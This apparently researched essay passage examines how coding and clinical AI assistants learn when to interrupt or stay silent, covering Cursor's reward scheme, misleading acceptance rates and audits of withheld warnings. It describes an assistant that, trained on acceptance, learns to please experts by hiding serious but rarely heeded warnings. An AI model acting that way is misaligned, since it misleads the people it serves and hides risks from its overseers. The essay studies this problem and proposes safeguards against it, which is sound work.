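*Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes a more direct method used by Cursor, which makes a code editor. The team taught the completion model itself when to stay silent, instead of adding a filter. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries different actions and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The model handled over 400 million requests a day, and the team could release a new version and collect users' responses to it within two hours.

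Their example gives a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence. If p is the chance of acceptance, the average reward for speaking is

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

Speaking therefore earns a positive average reward only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. At 40%, the average reward is 0.15, and at 10% it is −0.15. The threshold is the penalty divided by the sum of the reward and the penalty, so a designer who wanted the model to speak whenever the chance of acceptance is above 6.25% could set the reward to 15 and the penalty to 1. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the suggestion's size.

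The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so programmers were interrupted less but accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). If they had originally accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions, they would now accept about 30 of 79 and reject about 49 instead of 70. Jackson and colleagues don't report whether programmers finished sooner or wrote better code.

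### When acceptance misleads

A filter can raise the acceptance rate while hiding suggestions that programmers would have accepted, so the rate alone can mislead. Mozannar and colleagues' filter could have hidden 53% of suggestions. Programmers had accepted about 9% of those, which made up about a fifth of all accepted suggestions. Hiding the 53% would have raised the acceptance rate from 22.5% to about 38%.

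The problem is worse when interjections differ in importance. The table uses Cursor's example rewards to compare two hypothetical kinds of interjection that each take a minute of the expert's time.

| | Serious warning | Trivial suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the expert accepts it | 20% | 70% |
| Time saved if accepted | 60 minutes | 0.5 minutes |
| Average training reward | −0.05 | +0.45 |
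| Average net time saved | +11 minutes | −0.65 minutes |

Training an assistant on acceptance rates would teach it to show trivial suggestions that experts often accept and hide serious warnings that they rarely heed, even though the warnings would help them more. This is less of a problem for code completion, because accepting a suggestion usually saves some typing. But a medical warning may be valuable even if physicians heed it only one time in five.

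Clinicians' responses can also show almost nothing about which alerts are useful. In the Alabama study of allergy alerts, clinicians overrode 98.9% of alerts, and 98.5% of those where the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening. They overrode alerts equally often whether or not the patient had received the drug before. A filter trained to predict these responses could be right 98.9% of the time by hiding every alert. Overrides were more informative in Seoul, where physicians heeded appropriate alerts far more often than inappropriate ones. Learning from overrides therefore works worst where clinicians have stopped reading alerts, even though a filter is most needed there.

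Acceptance rates also depend on what counts as accepting. The 57% rate for MedGuard, the prescribing system mentioned earlier, includes clinicians who only added a missing diagnosis to the record. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* reports a 43% rate for a similar system, MedAware, but clinicians changed the prescription every time they accepted one of its alerts. MedAware's alerts may therefore be more useful despite the lower rate.

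A filter can even withhold suggestions when someone needs help. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025), in *Pre-Filtering Code Suggestions using Developer Behavioral Telemetry to Optimize LLM-Assisted Programming*, trained a filter on developers' typing, pauses and use of editing tools, but not on their code. The strongest predictor of acceptance was how often the developer had recently accepted suggestions. Frequent use of help functions and automatic fixes predicted rejection. Al Awad and colleagues suggest that people who are struggling are less receptive to interruptions. But they may also be rejecting suggestions because the suggestions are bad, in which case they need better suggestions rather than fewer.

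After the filter went live, it blocked 35% of requests for suggestions, and the acceptance rate rose from 18.4% to 34.2%. Blocking suggestions can't by itself explain the whole rise, because even if the filter had blocked only those that developers would have rejected, the rate would have reached only about 28%. Perhaps developers became more receptive once they saw fewer bad suggestions, or their tasks changed, or they got used to the tool. The study compared two periods and had only nine regular users, so it can't separate these explanations.

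When an assistant hides a warning, it also can't learn whether the expert would have heeded it, so if it wrongly predicts that nobody wants such warnings, the error can last indefinitely. Showing a small random share of the hidden remarks would reveal some of these mistakes, but human review is safer for dangerous problems.

### Silence as a decision

Google Labs' *The future of agentic coding is focus* calls for coding agents to treat silence as "an explicit decision" and says that interrupting a developer in flow has a real downside. It lists four things an agent can do: notify the developer, ask a question, draft some work or stay silent. This is a vision for future products, not a set of rules for how a model must behave. It doesn't say how large the downside of an interruption is, or which problems are serious enough to justify one anyway.

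In *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, a Google Labs paper, Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026) compared the public documentation of five coding agents, including GitHub's Copilot agent and Google's own Jules. They found no evidence that any of the agents calculated how disruptive an interruption would be or treated silence as an explicit choice. The agents may do more than their documentation describes. In the example above, Cursor's completion model, which was not in the comparison, receives a separate reward for staying silent, though it learns from whether users accept its suggestions.

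In Bui and Evangelopoulos's example of when silence is right, a payment company announces that it will retire an old version of its software in two weeks. The agent should say nothing at first, because the developer is dealing with an unrelated emergency and nothing has failed. It should speak once the developer starts editing the checkout code and tests show warnings.

### Measuring more than acceptance

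*Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) recommends that hospitals monitor how many alerts staff receive, whether staff can act on them, why they override them and what happens to safety afterwards, as well as the override rate. An AI assistant could ask experts whether a warning they dismissed was wrong, already known, badly timed or too minor. It is better to ask about only a small sample of dismissals, because each question is another interruption.

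The most direct measure is how many errors the assistant averts per interruption. A hospital can estimate this by showing alerts to some experts and running the assistant in shadow mode for others, as Penda did. Suppose each group makes 10,000 decisions. The shadow group makes 200 errors, while the group that sees alerts makes 140 and is interrupted 600 times. The assistant has averted 60 errors, or one for every ten interruptions, net of any it caused. With only 1,000 decisions per group, the same error rates would give 20 errors against 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

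This ratio shouldn't be the only target either, because an assistant could improve it by speaking only about the most obvious mistakes. Suppose a stricter setting makes 200 interruptions and averts 40 errors, or one error for every five interruptions. The looser setting averts 20 more errors but makes 400 more interruptions. If each interruption takes a minute, averting each extra error takes 20 minutes, and the hospital has to decide whether those errors are serious enough to justify that time.

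In an audit of silence, reviewers sample decisions on which the assistant showed nothing and judge whether it should have spoken. Bui and Evangelopoulos recommend showing reviewers only the evidence available at the time, since a warning can look obvious once they know the outcome. Their proposal also requires the assistant to log the messages it considered but withheld.

A random sample has to be large when experts rarely err. In the earlier example of a strict detector, the expert had made an error in one of every 122 cases where the assistant stayed silent, so reviewers who checked 100 silences would have a 44% chance of finding no errors. They would find more errors by concentrating on warnings that the assistant nearly showed. But they also need to check some decisions for which it considered no warning, because the log doesn't record problems the assistant never noticed.

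Reviewers' judgements can also show whether learning from feedback is helping. Bui and Evangelopoulos propose keeping a frozen copy of the assistant and comparing it with the version that has learned, on the same later decisions. If the adapted version gets more suggestions accepted but agrees with reviewers less often about when to speak, it has probably learned to please experts while leaving out useful warnings, and the hospital should go back to the frozen copy.
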